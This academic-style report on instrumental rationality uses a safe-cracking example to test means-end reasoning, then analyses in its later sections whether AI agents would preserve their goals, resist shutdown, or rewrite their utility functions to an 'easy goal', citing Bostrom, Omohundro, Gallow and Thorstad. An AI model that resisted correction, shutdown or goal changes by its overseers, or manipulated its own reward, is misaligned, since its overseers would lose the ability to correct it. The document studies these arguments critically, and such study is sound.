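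Kim's solution works better for deciding what to aim at than for deciding how long to think. Being a good son doesn't settle whether Steve should spend one minute or ten thinking about his mother's birthday present. People mostly rely on habits for that. Ada may always pause for a moment before dialling a code, without calculating what the pause is worth. We can assess her habit by its results over many locks, and she could change it if it served her badly, but she doesn't have to assess it each time. Acting from the habit isn't another decision, so the regress doesn't start.

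## How trivial means defeat the test

However long Ada reflects, the test is useful only if reflection can separate good means from bad ones. It can when she starts from a mistake, since a minute's thought replaces 1234 with 5678. It can't when a means is effective in a way that takes no skill or sense to find. If we call such a means trivial, the argument against the test is short:

1. All else being equal, it is rational for an agent to do something if she would believe, on careful reflection, that it is an effective means to her end.
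2. A trivial means is effective.
3. Anyone who reflects on a trivial means will notice that it is effective.
4. So, all else being equal, it is rational to take a trivial means.

Almost anyone can find a trivial means to almost any end, so a person who pursues an end badly can pass the test as easily as one who pursues it well. More reflection won't help, because the agent isn't making a mistake that she could correct. The clause "all else being equal" won't help much either, because many trivial means don't require the agent to give anything up. Since passing the test is enough to make an act rational, a defender can't dismiss an easy pass as harmless.

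"The trivial-means problem" is this report's name for several objections that philosophers have raised separately, mostly against theories of what gives people reasons to act. A means can also work by changing the goal, which raises separate questions about ends.

### Opening the safe by opening it

Suppose Ada asks herself how she is going to open the safe and answers, "By opening it." Nothing could be more effective, and she will be sure of this on reflection. But she has only repeated her end, without saying how she will achieve it.

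Foley's theory of belief runs into this problem because having a true belief is part of achieving the goal of truth, not a cause of achieving it. Suppose Tom believes, for no reason, that the number of blades of grass on his lawn is even. If he asks whether this belief serves the goal, he will say it does, because he thinks the number is even. His neighbour, who believes the number is odd, will likewise say that her belief does.

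Foley's demand for an uncontroversial argument excludes most such beliefs. Tom could argue, "The number is even, so the number is even", which can't lead from a truth to a falsehood. But on reflection he would be suspicious of the premise, because he has never counted the blades and has no other evidence. His belief therefore fails, as it should.

It is less clear that this demand for an argument follows from Foley's general formula. The demand and the formula give the same result if Tom stops believing that the number is even when he notices that he has no evidence, because he will then no longer think the belief serves the truth. If he notices this and goes on believing anyway, he will still say that the belief is true and so serves the goal. He then satisfies the formula without having an argument that he would accept, so the demand rules out a belief that the question about effectiveness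 alone would allow.

Foley's condition also has a gap, because it exempts beliefs that the person would, on reflection, think need no further support. Most people wouldn't exempt a belief about grass, but Alston's woman, who trusts her intuition far too much, would exempt many beliefs. Beliefs can fail the condition, which answers the charge of triviality, but how many fail depends on how demanding the believer is.

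The test for action has no such condition. Nothing in it prevents Ada from offering "By opening it" as her means.

### Dialling whatever code works

Ada's answer sounds better if she says that she will dial the code that opens the safe, because this mentions a physical action. But she has identified that action only by its success, so she is no better off than an investor who resolves to buy whichever shares will rise most.

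This case is especially difficult for the test because dialling 9012 and dialling the code that opens the safe are the same act under two descriptions. The act fails the test under the first description and passes under the second, so the test gives no settled result until we specify which descriptions count.

In *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability*, Elson asks how finely we should divide a person's options. Someone facing three buttons can push A, but perhaps pushing A instead of B and pushing A instead of C are also separate options. Elson thinks the answer doesn't affect his theory, because her chance of getting what she wants is the same under all three descriptions, though he grants that there may be hidden dangers here.

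Describing a means by its success seems relevant, because it alters the chance that the means will work. Ada might give herself a 95 per cent chance of opening the safe if she dials 5678. If she dials the code that opens it, the chance is 100 per cent. If both are on her list of options, a calculation of expected utility will rank the second higher, even though she can't use it.

### One code in ten thousand

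Now suppose Ada has forgotten the code completely and dials four digits at random, with one chance in ten thousand of getting it right. If "effective" means only that an act makes success more likely, she will agree on reflection that dialling at random is effective. If it means that the act will probably succeed, random dialling doesn't count as effective, but neither does the best available treatment for a disease that kills most patients.

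Small chances can also add up. If Ada tries every code in order, taking ten seconds over each, she is certain to open the safe within about 28 hours, and on average will take 14. Her first step, dialing 0000, has the same chance of working as an idle guess. If we judged each act by its own chance of success, we couldn't distinguish starting this plan from making an idle guess.

Philosophers have mostly discussed small contributions under the heading of promotion, where an act promotes an end when it furthers it. They usually assume that a person with a reason to bring something about also has a reason to do whatever promotes it. In Elson's example, Rhys wants to win a bicycle in a raffle with 500 tickets, and if he buys *n* tickets his chance of winning is *n*/500. He has most reason to buy all 500, but he also seems to have some reason to buy ten, which would give him a 2 per cent chance.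 So whether an act promotes an end is a separate question from how much it promotes it.

If small contributions count, people have some surprising reasons. Mark Schroeder, a philosopher who explains reasons in terms of desires, discusses one in his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). A car contains a person's recommended daily intake of iron, so it seems that people have a reason to eat their cars. Schroeder accepts that they do, but says the reason is extremely weak, and that the claim sounds false because people don't normally mention reasons that are so heavily outweighed.

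Elson defends weak reasons with a case about money. He has $10,000 and wants to have $20,000 in ten years, and he can do five things:

| Action | Chance of having $20,000 in ten years |
|---|---|
| Invest all the money | 0.7 |
| Put it all in a savings account | 0.3 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 |
| Give half to charity | 0.05 |
| Give it all to charity | 0.01 |

On this theory, an agent's wish to double his money gives him some reason to give half of it away, because giving it all away would be worse. Adding a second desire makes this sound less absurd. Suppose he also strongly wants to have donated something to his old college, a charity. Only giving half and giving all satisfy that desire, and they satisfy it equally well. He should obviously give half, and the obvious reason is that he will then have a better chance of doubling his money.

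Elson's case makes it plausible that very weak reasons exist and matter once stronger ones have cancelled out. This doesn't rescue the reflective test, because an act either passes or fails it, however weak the reason for the act. We can harmlessly tell Ada that she has a minute reason to dial at random. But if we tell her that dialling at random is rational, all else being equal, we are saying the same thing about it as about dialling 5678.

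### Getting closer without getting there

Some philosophers think an act can further an end without making it more likely. In *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, Sharadin (2014) imagines a person who wants to live forever and can take a pill that will give her another thousand years. Her chance of living forever is zero with or without the pill. Sharadin thinks she still has a reason to take it, because the world would then fit her desire better. On his account, an act promotes a desire if it either improves this fit or raises the chance of satisfying the desire.

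DiPaolo and Behrends (2015) point out in *Reason to Promotion Inferences* that someone who wants to live forever probably also wants to live another thousand years. That more modest desire would explain her reason to take the pill. In *Checking the Neighborhood*, Sharadin (2016) answers a similar objection about a woman who wants none of her desires satisfied. The objection is that her reason to frustrate some of them may come from a further desire to have fewer satisfied. Sharadin replies that the best explanation of why she has reason to have that further desire is her original, impossible one.

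Fit gives odd results when the two parts of Sharadin's account conflict. In his example, Julie wants six bars of chocolate and has five. She can give up four for a bet with a small chance of winning five more. The bet promotes her desire because it makes six bars more likely, although it will probably leave her with one.

Sharadin and Dellsén's later account, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, avoids this result by combining fit with probability. They score each possible outcome by how well it fits the desire, then average the scores, weighting each by its probability. Suppose we measure fit by the fraction of the six bars Julie has, and the bet has a 1 per cent chance of winning. Keeping five bars scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Betting scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/6, or 0.175, so she should keep her chocolate.

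That is sensible if five bars are nearly as good to her as six. But if she is following a recipe that needs all six, the bet might be the only thing worth trying. Elson objects that expected fit cannot account for all-or-nothing ends like this.

Elson also has a simple way of producing trivial means to impossible ends. Suppose someone's greatest wish is to reach another star in her lifetime, which she knows she can't do. At the right time of day, taking the lift to the top of a tall building would bring her very slightly closer to one. Elson thinks her wish gives her no reason to take the lift, and he seems right. When we judge means, it is better to count only increases in the chance of success, and to treat an extra thousand years of life as a separate end for those who want it.

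### What will happen anyway

Suppose the safe has a timer that will open it at noon whatever anybody does. Ada wants it open by noon, and at half past eleven she begins to hum. She knows that if she hums, the safe will be open by noon. If that is enough to make humming an effective means, humming passes the test, and so does everything else she could do.

The same problem arises in formal logic. In *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022) define an instrument for a purpose as a type of action that has led to the purpose for the agent at least once and that she expects to lead to it in the immediate future. They note that their basic definitions make every type of action an instrument for bringing about logical truths, because logical truths hold whatever anyone does. If Ada has ever hummed, humming is an instrument for making it true that the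 safe is either open or not open.

One proposed remedy is a stricter notion, that of an instrument for *producing* something. It requires that the purpose isn't true yet and that it stays untrue in at least one future the agent expects. Logical truths never meet the first condition because they are already true. Humming fails the second if Ada knows about the timer, because her purpose then comes true in every future she expects.

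This notion would wrongly exclude some ends that already hold. If a burglar is trying to open the safe and Ada wants it to stay shut, she can still act to keep it shut. Van Berkel and colleagues put such acts in a separate category, "preserving", which they take from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. For von Wright, an act preserves a state if the state already holds, continues because of the act, and would otherwise have ended.

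Humming is fairly easy to dismiss because it has no effect on the safe. A harder case, Buttons, comes from a 2011 paper by Jeff Behrends and Joshua DiPaolo, and Coates (2014) reproduces it in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*. Debbie has some desire, and there are three buttons in front of her. Pushing A or B is certain to satisfy the desire, and pushing C will leave it unsatisfied. She pushes A, but if she hadn't, she would have pushed B. She would have got what she wanted either way, yet it is hard to deny that pushing A promotes her desire, since it brings about what she wants.

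### Requiring the act to make a difference

The natural way to exclude humming is to require that an act make the end more likely. DiPaolo and Behrends call the obvious next question, "more likely than what?", the Baseline Question. Philosophers have given it at least six answers, which lead to different verdicts on Debbie:

| Who proposed it | What the chance of success must exceed | Does pushing A promote Debbie's desire? |
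|---|---|---|
| Stephen Finlay | The chance if she hadn't done the act | No, because she would have pushed B |
| Schroeder | The chance if she had done nothing | Yes, if doing nothing would leave her desire unsatisfied |
| Coates | The "antecedent intrinsic likelihood" of success | Yes |
| Eden Lin | The chance just before she acted | Only if there was some chance that she would push C |
| Elson | The chance under the worst thing she can do | Yes, if she is able to push C |
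| Sharadin and Dellsén | The chance (or expected fit) under a named alternative | Yes, compared with C, but not compared with B |

Finlay's baseline excludes humming, but it also excludes pushing A. Schroeder's baseline has trouble when the best thing to do is nothing. In Elson's example, someone offers you £1,000 to do nothing for ten minutes. You seem to have a reason to do nothing, but doing nothing can't make the money more likely than doing nothing does.

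Coates thinks both baselines fail because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. He compares the chance of success after the act with the intrinsic likelihood of success beforehand, which leaves out facts about who would have stepped in. A fair die has a one in six intrinsic likelihood of landing on three, even if God would keep it rolling until it did. Before Debbie acted, she might have pushed C, or the world might have ended. So success wasn't certain in Coates's sense until she pushed A.

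On the ordinary way of calculating, as Sharadin shows, success was certain all along. If Debbie pushes A, she gets what she wants, and if she doesn't, she pushes B and gets it anyway:

*P*(success) = *P*(A) × 1 + *P*(not A) × 1 = 1.

Coates therefore needs a clear line between intrinsic facts and other facts, and Sharadin doubts that there is one for desires. Sharadin also points out that some desires have an intrinsic likelihood of 1, such as the desire to have at least one desire. He and Coates could agree that nothing promotes this desire and that it gives nobody a reason to do anything. That is the right result for a trivial end, because anyone who has the desire has already satisfied it.

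Lin's baseline is attractively simple, but it makes the value of a means depend on what the agent was likely to do. Sharadin and Dellsén describe Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon. He has an 88 per cent chance of training regularly, a 10 per cent chance of training sporadically and a 2 per cent chance of not training. His chances of finishing are then 95 per cent, 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively. Before he begins, his overall chance of finishing is about 86 per cent:

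0.88 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.856.

If he trains sporadically, his chance falls to 20 per cent, so on Lin's account sporadic training works against his goal. The same training would promote the goal for a lazier man who probably wouldn't have trained at all. Elson makes the case more extreme by removing button B. If Debbie is completely certain to push A rather than C, pushing A no longer raises the chance of anything, so she loses her reason to push it just because she is certain to do so.

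Elson therefore asks whether Debbie *can* push C, regardless of how likely she is to do so. If she can, pushing A promotes her desire. If C is in a locked glass case, nothing she does makes any difference, so pushing A doesn't promote her desire, even though it causes what she wants. Elson admits that some people will find this counterintuitive. But he hopes that he didn't promote the heat death of the universe by pacing around his room, and he thinks it obvious that shooting Smith doesn't promote Smith's being dead by the end of the century if Smith would otherwise die of old age before then.

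Whatever we decide about promotion, Elson's question seems the right one to add to the reflective test. Pushing A instead of C takes a little sense if Debbie can reach C, but none if she can't. The "producing" condition of van Berkel and colleagues is slightly worse here, because it depends on which futures the agent expects. If Debbie knows she would never push C, she expects no future in which she fails, so pushing A doesn't count as producing her success.

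But a baseline solves the problem only for ends that are certain to come about. Dialling at random gives Ada a better chance of opening the safe than not dialling. "Dialling the code that opens the safe" is better than anything else she could name, and "opening it" is better than leaving it shut. A higher baseline would exclude random dialling, but it would also exclude other means. Elson considers using the average over everything the agent can do. Rhys, who can buy anything from no tickets to 500, would then fail to promote his goal by buying ten.

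### Requiring the best available means

Another repair lets an act pass only if the agent would believe, on reflection, that no available means is better. As long as Ada can remember 5678, this rules out dialling at random. It also replaces a yes-or-no question with a ranking. Elson thinks that when only one end matters, ranking the options by their chance of success is enough to show what a person has most reason to do. When other things matter too, the ranking has to account for the options' downsides, as expected utility does.

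The requirement is harsh on good means that fall just short of the best. Elson makes this complaint about Justin Snedegar's theory that there is a reason for an option only if it promotes some objective better than every alternative does. On that theory, Rhys would have no reason to buy 499 of the 500 tickets. The complaint has less force against the reflective test, since someone who could just as easily have bought all 500 has made a small mistake. Still, it seems wrong to class him with someone who wanted the bicycle and bought no tickets.

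The requirement is also lenient when every option is poor. Van Berkel and colleagues observe that if means are judged only against each other, a lottery ticket is an excellent means of winning the lottery, because there is no other way to win. They suggest adding a threshold, such as success in at least half of past attempts. They would also require a minimum number of attempts. Otherwise, a beginner who hit the bullseye with his first dart would count throwing darts as an excellent way to hit it.

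Thresholds suit someone choosing a tool for regular use, but they suit Ada less well if she has one attempt, no memory of the code and nothing to lose. In that case she might as well guess. A means with a tiny chance of success is trivial only when the agent has something better to do, so it seems right to let a guess pass the test when she doesn't.

Letting only the best means pass makes the problem of means described by their success worse. Under the original test, dialling 5678 and dialling the code that opens the safe both passed. Now dialling 5678 fails, because Ada is more certain that dialling the code that opens the safe would work. We therefore need to decide which means count as options before we rank them.

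### Requiring a description the agent can act on

In *Options and the Subjective Ought* (2012), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a person's options are the decisions she can make, partly because people can be wrong about which physical acts they can perform. What a person ought to do given her beliefs shouldn't depend on facts about her physical abilities that she is unaware of.

Hedden's proposal gives a neat answer to the problem about the code. We should ask what would happen if Ada *decided* to dial the code that opens the safe. Presumably she would stand in front of the lock with no digits in mind and have to guess or start thinking. If she decided to dial 5678, by contrast, she would press those four buttons. On reflection, Ada would know that deciding to dial the code that opens the safe doesn't guarantee that she will dial it.

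It also determines which description of 9012 to judge. Ada can decide to dial those four digits, so that description applies, and the act fails.

The drawback is that we can't tell from a description's wording whether an agent can use it. "Dial the code on this slip of paper" contains no digits, but Ada can follow it if she has the slip in her hand. A safe-cracker who can feel when each digit is right may be able to act on "dial the code that opens it". To apply the repair, we have to know what the agent knows how to do, and she may be wrong about that herself. If a man would remain convinced that he can open locks by feel however long he reflected, he will pass the test each time he tries, even though he fails to open the lock.

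### Requiring an end stated apart from the means

Ada's first answer, that she would open the safe by opening it, suggests a different rule. We could require that she be able to state her end without mentioning the means, and the means without mentioning the end. "The safe is open" and "I dial 5678" satisfy this rule, and whether dialing 5678 leads to the safe being open is a real question. "I open it" and "I dial the code that opens it" both break it.

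But some people have ends that include the way of achieving them. A climber who wants to climb a mountain by its north face won't accept a helicopter ride to the summit. If we say that her end is to be at the top and that the north face is her means, we misdescribe what she wants. Likewise, a full description of playing a sonata includes playing its first bar, which is also a sensible way to begin.

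A weaker rule allows these cases. It requires only that, as far as the meanings of the words go, the agent could take the means and still not achieve the end. The climber could set out up the north face and turn back, and the pianist could play the first bar and break down in the second. The rule still excludes Ada's case, because she couldn't open the safe and fail to open it. It also allows some feeble means, such as typing a fresh title page every morning in order to write a novel, so it works best together with a comparison between options.

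Neither rule excludes the case of Tom and his lawn. His end is to have true beliefs and no false ones, which he can state without mentioning grass, and he could believe that the number of blades is even when it is odd. He passes the test because, when he asks himself whether the belief is true, he consults that same belief. We still need something like Foley's demand for an argument to exclude it.

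Both rules also assume that we know the agent's end. Ada can tell us hers, but an observer who knew only the digits she pressed could always say that pressing them was her goal, and then she couldn't have chosen a better means.

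## Whether giving up a goal is a failure to take the means to it

An agent can also make its actions fit its goals by changing its goals. If Ada stopped wanting to open the safe, she could leave it shut without making any mistake. But giving up the goal would not help her open it. Some AI researchers infer from this that a rational agent able to change its own goals would usually avoid doing so.

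The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this claim in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included it in a broader thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that certain means are useful for almost any end. His list of such means includes keeping one's goals, staying alive, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains the reasoning with Bostrom's example of a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. If somebody altered the machine to want as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips. So while it still wants paperclips, it has a reason to prevent the alteration.

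This reasoning doesn't depend on the goal being to make paperclips. That matters because Bostrom also holds the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If the thesis is true, we can't infer a machine's goals from its being very intelligent, but we might still be able to predict some of the means it will use.

Sometimes, though, an agent can serve its goal better by changing it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an agent that might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be readier to deal with it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent, Sia, that wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing it makes Sia want only to push the right button, and pushing the right button restores the original desire. In ten pushes, Sia can push the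 left button five times by letting its goal change back and forth. If it insisted on keeping its goal, it could never push the left button.

### Looking for the moment of failure

Bostrom's claim is about what agents would usually do, so it allows for exceptions. Southan, Ward and Semler object to the claim itself in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They distinguish means-rationality, their term for instrumental rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality. An agent that gives up a goal is therefore irrational in this sense only if, at some time, it had the goal and failed to take a means that the goal required.

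Southan and colleagues think that giving up a goal never makes an agent fail to take the means to a goal it still has. Before the agent gives up the goal, it can do everything the goal requires. Afterwards it does nothing for the goal, but by then it no longer has the goal.

A critic replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal before the second and never finish. She knows this, but she paints all day without pressing it. If the timing argument is right, she is never irrational, because she works on the wall while she has the goal and stops only when she no longer has it. The critic answers that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and pressing is necessary for achieving it. That would make her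 means-end incoherent, like the woman who intends to buy a car but won't make an offer.

Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational to ensure now that one will later lack a necessary means. If Marian had thrown away the paint for the second day, they could call that a mistake. But they make an exception when the means she will lack is the goal itself. The wall goes unfinished only on the second day, and by then Marian is no longer trying to finish it. They think she doesn't violate means-rationality by setting herself up to fail at a goal she won't have when she fails.

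The critic thinks they misidentify the failure, because people are irrational about means when they don't take the means their ends require, whether or not they still have those ends when things go wrong. The exception also seems to excuse too much. Suppose a climber who wants to reach the summit tomorrow doesn't bother to secure his tent tonight, and the wind blows him off the mountain to his death. He will have no goals tomorrow, so he won't fail to achieve any goal he has then, but he plainly neglected a means to reaching the summit.

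The critic seems right about Marian, but Marian doesn't exactly give up her goal. She keeps it throughout the first day and lets it lapse overnight. Suppose instead that at noon on the first day she decides she doesn't care about the wall, and puts down her brush. From then on she has no reason to press the button, so it isn't incoherent for her to leave it alone. On the wide-scope reading of the instrumental requirement, dropping an end is one way to comply with it. The timing argument therefore works for an agent that drops a goal outright, but not for one that still has the goal while it allows something to take the goal away.

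Even for an agent that drops its goal outright, the argument doesn't establish as much as Southan and colleagues conclude. They reject the claim that a rational agent will *tend* to preserve its goals because this makes it better at achieving them. Yet Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely, and says the argument isn't a prediction of what agents will do. If so, the tendency could still exist. Rationality doesn't forbid Marian to drop her goal at noon, but if she wants only a blue wall, none of her desires gives her a reason to drop it. An agent that acts only on its goals will seldom do something that none of them favours.

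It also matters whether the agent wants something only on the condition that he still wants it later. A father might put money in trust for his daughter in case dementia makes him stop caring about her. He wants her to have the money whether or not he still wants it by then. But someone who fancies cake tomorrow probably wants it only if he still fancies it then, and he loses nothing if the craving passes overnight. Keeping a goal is a means to achieving it only when the goal is like the father's. Omohundro and Bostrom have this kind of goal in mind, since their paperclip maker wants paperclips to exist, not merely to satisfy its cravings for them.

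### Paperclips on Monday, cakes on Tuesday

To illustrate the difference, suppose a machine works for two days and makes 10 paperclips a day while paperclips are its goal. After the first day, it can switch its goal to cakes and bake 10 cakes on the second day instead of making paperclips. It can also switch to an easy goal, one that anything would satisfy, and then do nothing. Each paperclip or cake is worth 1 to a machine that wants it, and the easy goal is worth 100 a day, the maximum for any goal.

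| Choice after the first day | Judged by its present goal | Judged by the goal it has each day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making paperclips | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Switch to cakes | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Switch to the easy goal | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 100 = 110 |

The machine will keep its present goal if it judges its future by that goal. But if it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, it has no reason to prefer paperclips to cakes, and a strong reason to prefer the easy goal to both.

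*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, 2016) proves general results of this kind for a mathematical model of agents that can rewrite themselves. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so its best option is to adopt one that gives everything the highest possible score. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour, so it will change itself only in ways that do no harm by its present standards.

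They also describe an "ignorant" agent, which uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee that changing its goal will change what it does. In the example, an ignorant machine expects 20 paperclips whether or not it switches, so it might switch to cakes without seeing any harm in it. Omohundro's reasoning therefore holds only for agents that judge by their present goals and understand what changing them would do.

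Southan denies that the timing argument relies on either way of scoring, though it might seem to depend on judging each day by that day's goal. His point is only that giving up a goal leaves none of the agent's goals unsatisfied. Giving it up needn't satisfy anything, and the argument isn't about what would satisfy an agent most. In his terms, the machine that switches to cakes fails by *the* goal of making paperclips, but not by *its* goal.

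This separates Southan from anyone who thinks the machine ought to choose the easy goal. But he still has to deny that rationality requires the machine to judge its second day by its present goal. If rationality required this, the machine would be irrational to switch to cakes while it still wanted paperclips, because switching would mean making 10 fewer of them. So although Southan needn't accept the scores in the last column, he has to reject the other column as a standard that every rational agent must meet. The father's case makes that rejection hard to accept. If the father refused to set up the trust because he might not care by then, we would doubt that he really wanted his daughter to have the money.

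Adopting the easy goal is also a trivial means that works by altering the end. Whether it passes the reflective test depends on how we describe the end. If the end is making paperclips, the machine would see on reflection that adopting the easy goal produces 10 fewer, so the act fails. If the end is having its goals satisfied, whatever they are, the machine would see that nothing could work better, so the act passes. In the case of the high-school sweetheart, it seemed best to hold the end fixed while judging the means. Doing so here excludes the easy goal only if the end is something like making paperclips. If an agent wants only to have its goals satisfied, adopting the easy goal is a trivial means to that end, and reflection will not give it a reason to refuse.

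### Desires drawn at random

Gallow studies goal preservation by asking how many of the desires an agent might have would favour keeping those desires. He represents the desires of an agent, Sia, as a number for each way the world could turn out. He models our ignorance of these numbers by assuming that they all have the same expected value, that each is as likely to be above that value by a given amount as below it, and that we learn nothing about the others from learning one. He proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act when it faces a single choice between two.

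Choices made in stages can be different. Suppose Sia must decide whether to keep its desires or change them, and will afterwards choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If it changes its desires, it will certainly choose *a*. If it keeps them, it will choose whichever prize it now prefers. There are three outcomes to compare:

- getting *a* with its desires changed;
- getting *a* with its desires kept;
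- getting *b* with its desires kept.

Sia will keep its desires if the best of the three outcomes is one of the two in which it keeps them. Gallow concludes that the chance of this is more than 50 per cent. If we also assume that the three numbers come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be best, so the chance is two in three. With ten prizes, the chance would be ten in eleven, because Sia could pick any of the ten if it kept its desires.

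The result depends on the later choice. A Sia with changed desires is like an agent whose buyer always picks *a*, and most people would rather choose for themselves. Gallow expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions, but he can't say how common they are. He also judges every outcome by the desires Sia has when it decides, so his calculation can't refute Southan and colleagues. It shows how far judging by present desires favours keeping them, even when we don't know what they are.

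Gallow finds no similar bias towards staying alive or acquiring resources. He does find one towards acts that may lead to further choices, but this bias can be dangerous. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of being killed, and will face the same choice again each time it survives. If Sia settles on a complete plan at the start, it is much more likely to play the first round, because many more of the possible plans begin that way.

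Developers do not choose a machine's desires at random. Gallow notes that a machine trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could, but he sets this aside to treat Bostrom's argument charitably. The point also applies to Gallow's own result, since a machine trained to accept correction might have desires that favour letting people change them.

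### From useful to worth pursuing

Even if keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it, it doesn't follow that the agent will try to keep it. Thorstad (2026) complains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that some means would help with many goals to the claim that many agents would pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

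Cost alone can break the connection. Suppose the paperclip machine could spend half of its first day installing a lock that would prevent anyone from changing its goal. It would then make 5 paperclips on the first day and 10 on the second, or 15 in all. If it doesn't install the lock and there is a probability *p* that someone will switch it to cakes, it can expect

10 + 10 × (1 − *p*) = 20 − 10*p*.

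The lock is worth installing only if *p* is greater than one half. A machine that cared only about paperclips would reasonably leave its goal unprotected if it thought interference fairly unlikely.

An agent's other goals can have a larger effect. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that we can't infer that an agent will resist being shut down just because survival would serve one of its goals, since we also need to know what else it wants and how strongly. The same is true of keeping goals. Suppose the paperclip machine also wants to respect its makers' wishes, and values doing so as much as 15 paperclips. If they ask to switch it to cakes, agreeing is worth 25 (10 + 15) and refusing is worth 20. Even judging entirely by its present goals, the machine should agree, and giving up one goal is then the best means to the others.

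Agents that do protect their goals can also differ greatly in how far they go. Bostrom's thesis supports fears of catastrophe only if they would go to extremes, and Thorstad treats the claim that they would as separate and much stronger. He gives himself as an example, since he hopes to be paid every month but does not want to rule the world.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the contrastive account of promotion, on which an act promotes a goal only by comparison with some alternative. His main target is the claim that nearly any agent has a reason to acquire vast resources. Vast resources would promote almost any goal compared with having none, but this is worrying only if the agent has to choose between the two. Compared with moderate resources, vast ones often don't promote the agent's goal. If Sharadin wants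 a stick of gum from the corner shop, a dollar will serve him as well as a million. He thinks accounts of promotion based on fit don't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

His objection seems weaker against keeping goals than against hoarding resources. If somebody proposes to switch the machine from paperclips to cakes, it can only keep its goal or lose it, and keeping it promotes the making of paperclips. The objection is stronger against drastic ways of keeping the goal. If the makers would leave the machine alone when asked, disabling them would produce no more paperclips than asking would. How far the machine would go therefore depends on both its goal and which other means would work.

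Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis. He treats an agent's goals as randomly generated, much as Gallow does, and concludes that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. But without knowing the goals, we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power. He thinks the thesis is a better guide to agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

He lists keeping one's goals among the means that others have proposed, but we can't use his model to work out whether an agent would keep its goals, because the model assumes that the agent will go on maximising the same utility function. Gallow's example is more useful here because it compares the agent with an altered version of itself.

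### Whether reflection reaches the goals

In all these arguments, the agent considers changing a goal only to serve the goals it already has. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), suggest that a highly intelligent agent could think about its goals more critically. In their view, the standard argument that AI endangers humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us and escape our control depends on general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means. If the two claims concern different kinds of intelligence, they can't be combined into a valid argument.

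The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. A machine much better than people at finding means could defeat them whether or not it ever questioned its goal. It could also think at length about whether paperclips are worth making, and might still decide whether to change its goal by working out how many paperclips would result.

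Häggström seems right that such a machine is possible. An agent can consider a question without being moved by the answer, as plenty of people do when they conclude that an ambition is pointless and carry on pursuing it. Müller and Cannon's suggestion is more promising as a claim about machines that people actually build. A system trained on a great deal of human writing might learn to reconsider its aims, or at least to limit them, because people do.

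Thorstad offers a small piece of evidence for this. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no, explaining that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. It had weighed the goal he gave it against others he hadn't mentioned. But this was one hypothetical question to a model that Thorstad describes as far from the best, and its answer is weak evidence of how it would actually behave.

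Southan and colleagues don't need to settle this question. They assume that a superintelligent machine wouldn't choose its ends for reasons, because if it did, it would be easy to show that it might change them. The reflective test can also leave the question open, since it assesses means to goals the agent has. Even if the paperclip machine would conclude on reflection that paperclips are worthless, running its wire-bending equipment is still an effective means of making them. We can criticise the machine for not thinking about what it wants, but that is a criticism of its end.

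To apply either criticism, we have to know what the agent's goal is. A machine that makes 10 paperclips on Monday and 10 cakes on Tuesday may have given up its goal overnight. It may also have wanted 10 of each from the start, in which case baking the cakes was the next step toward the same goal.

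## Reading goals off an AI system's behaviour

Someone who sees only what the machine makes can't tell which of these accounts is right, or whether the machine has failed. If it bakes only 7 cakes on Tuesday, he might conclude that it baked badly or that its goal was to bake exactly 7.

With people this is less of a problem, because they can usually tell us what they want, as Ada can. AI developers know what they trained a system to do, but it may have learned to pursue something else. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give the example of a content recommender. We might suspect that it is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know how. We would then have to infer its goal from the same behaviour we wanted to assess.

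### A goal that fits anything

There is a simple recipe for a goal that makes any behaviour look perfect. It gives the system 1 whenever it does what it would in fact do in the circumstances, and 0 whenever it does anything else:

*u*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would do *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

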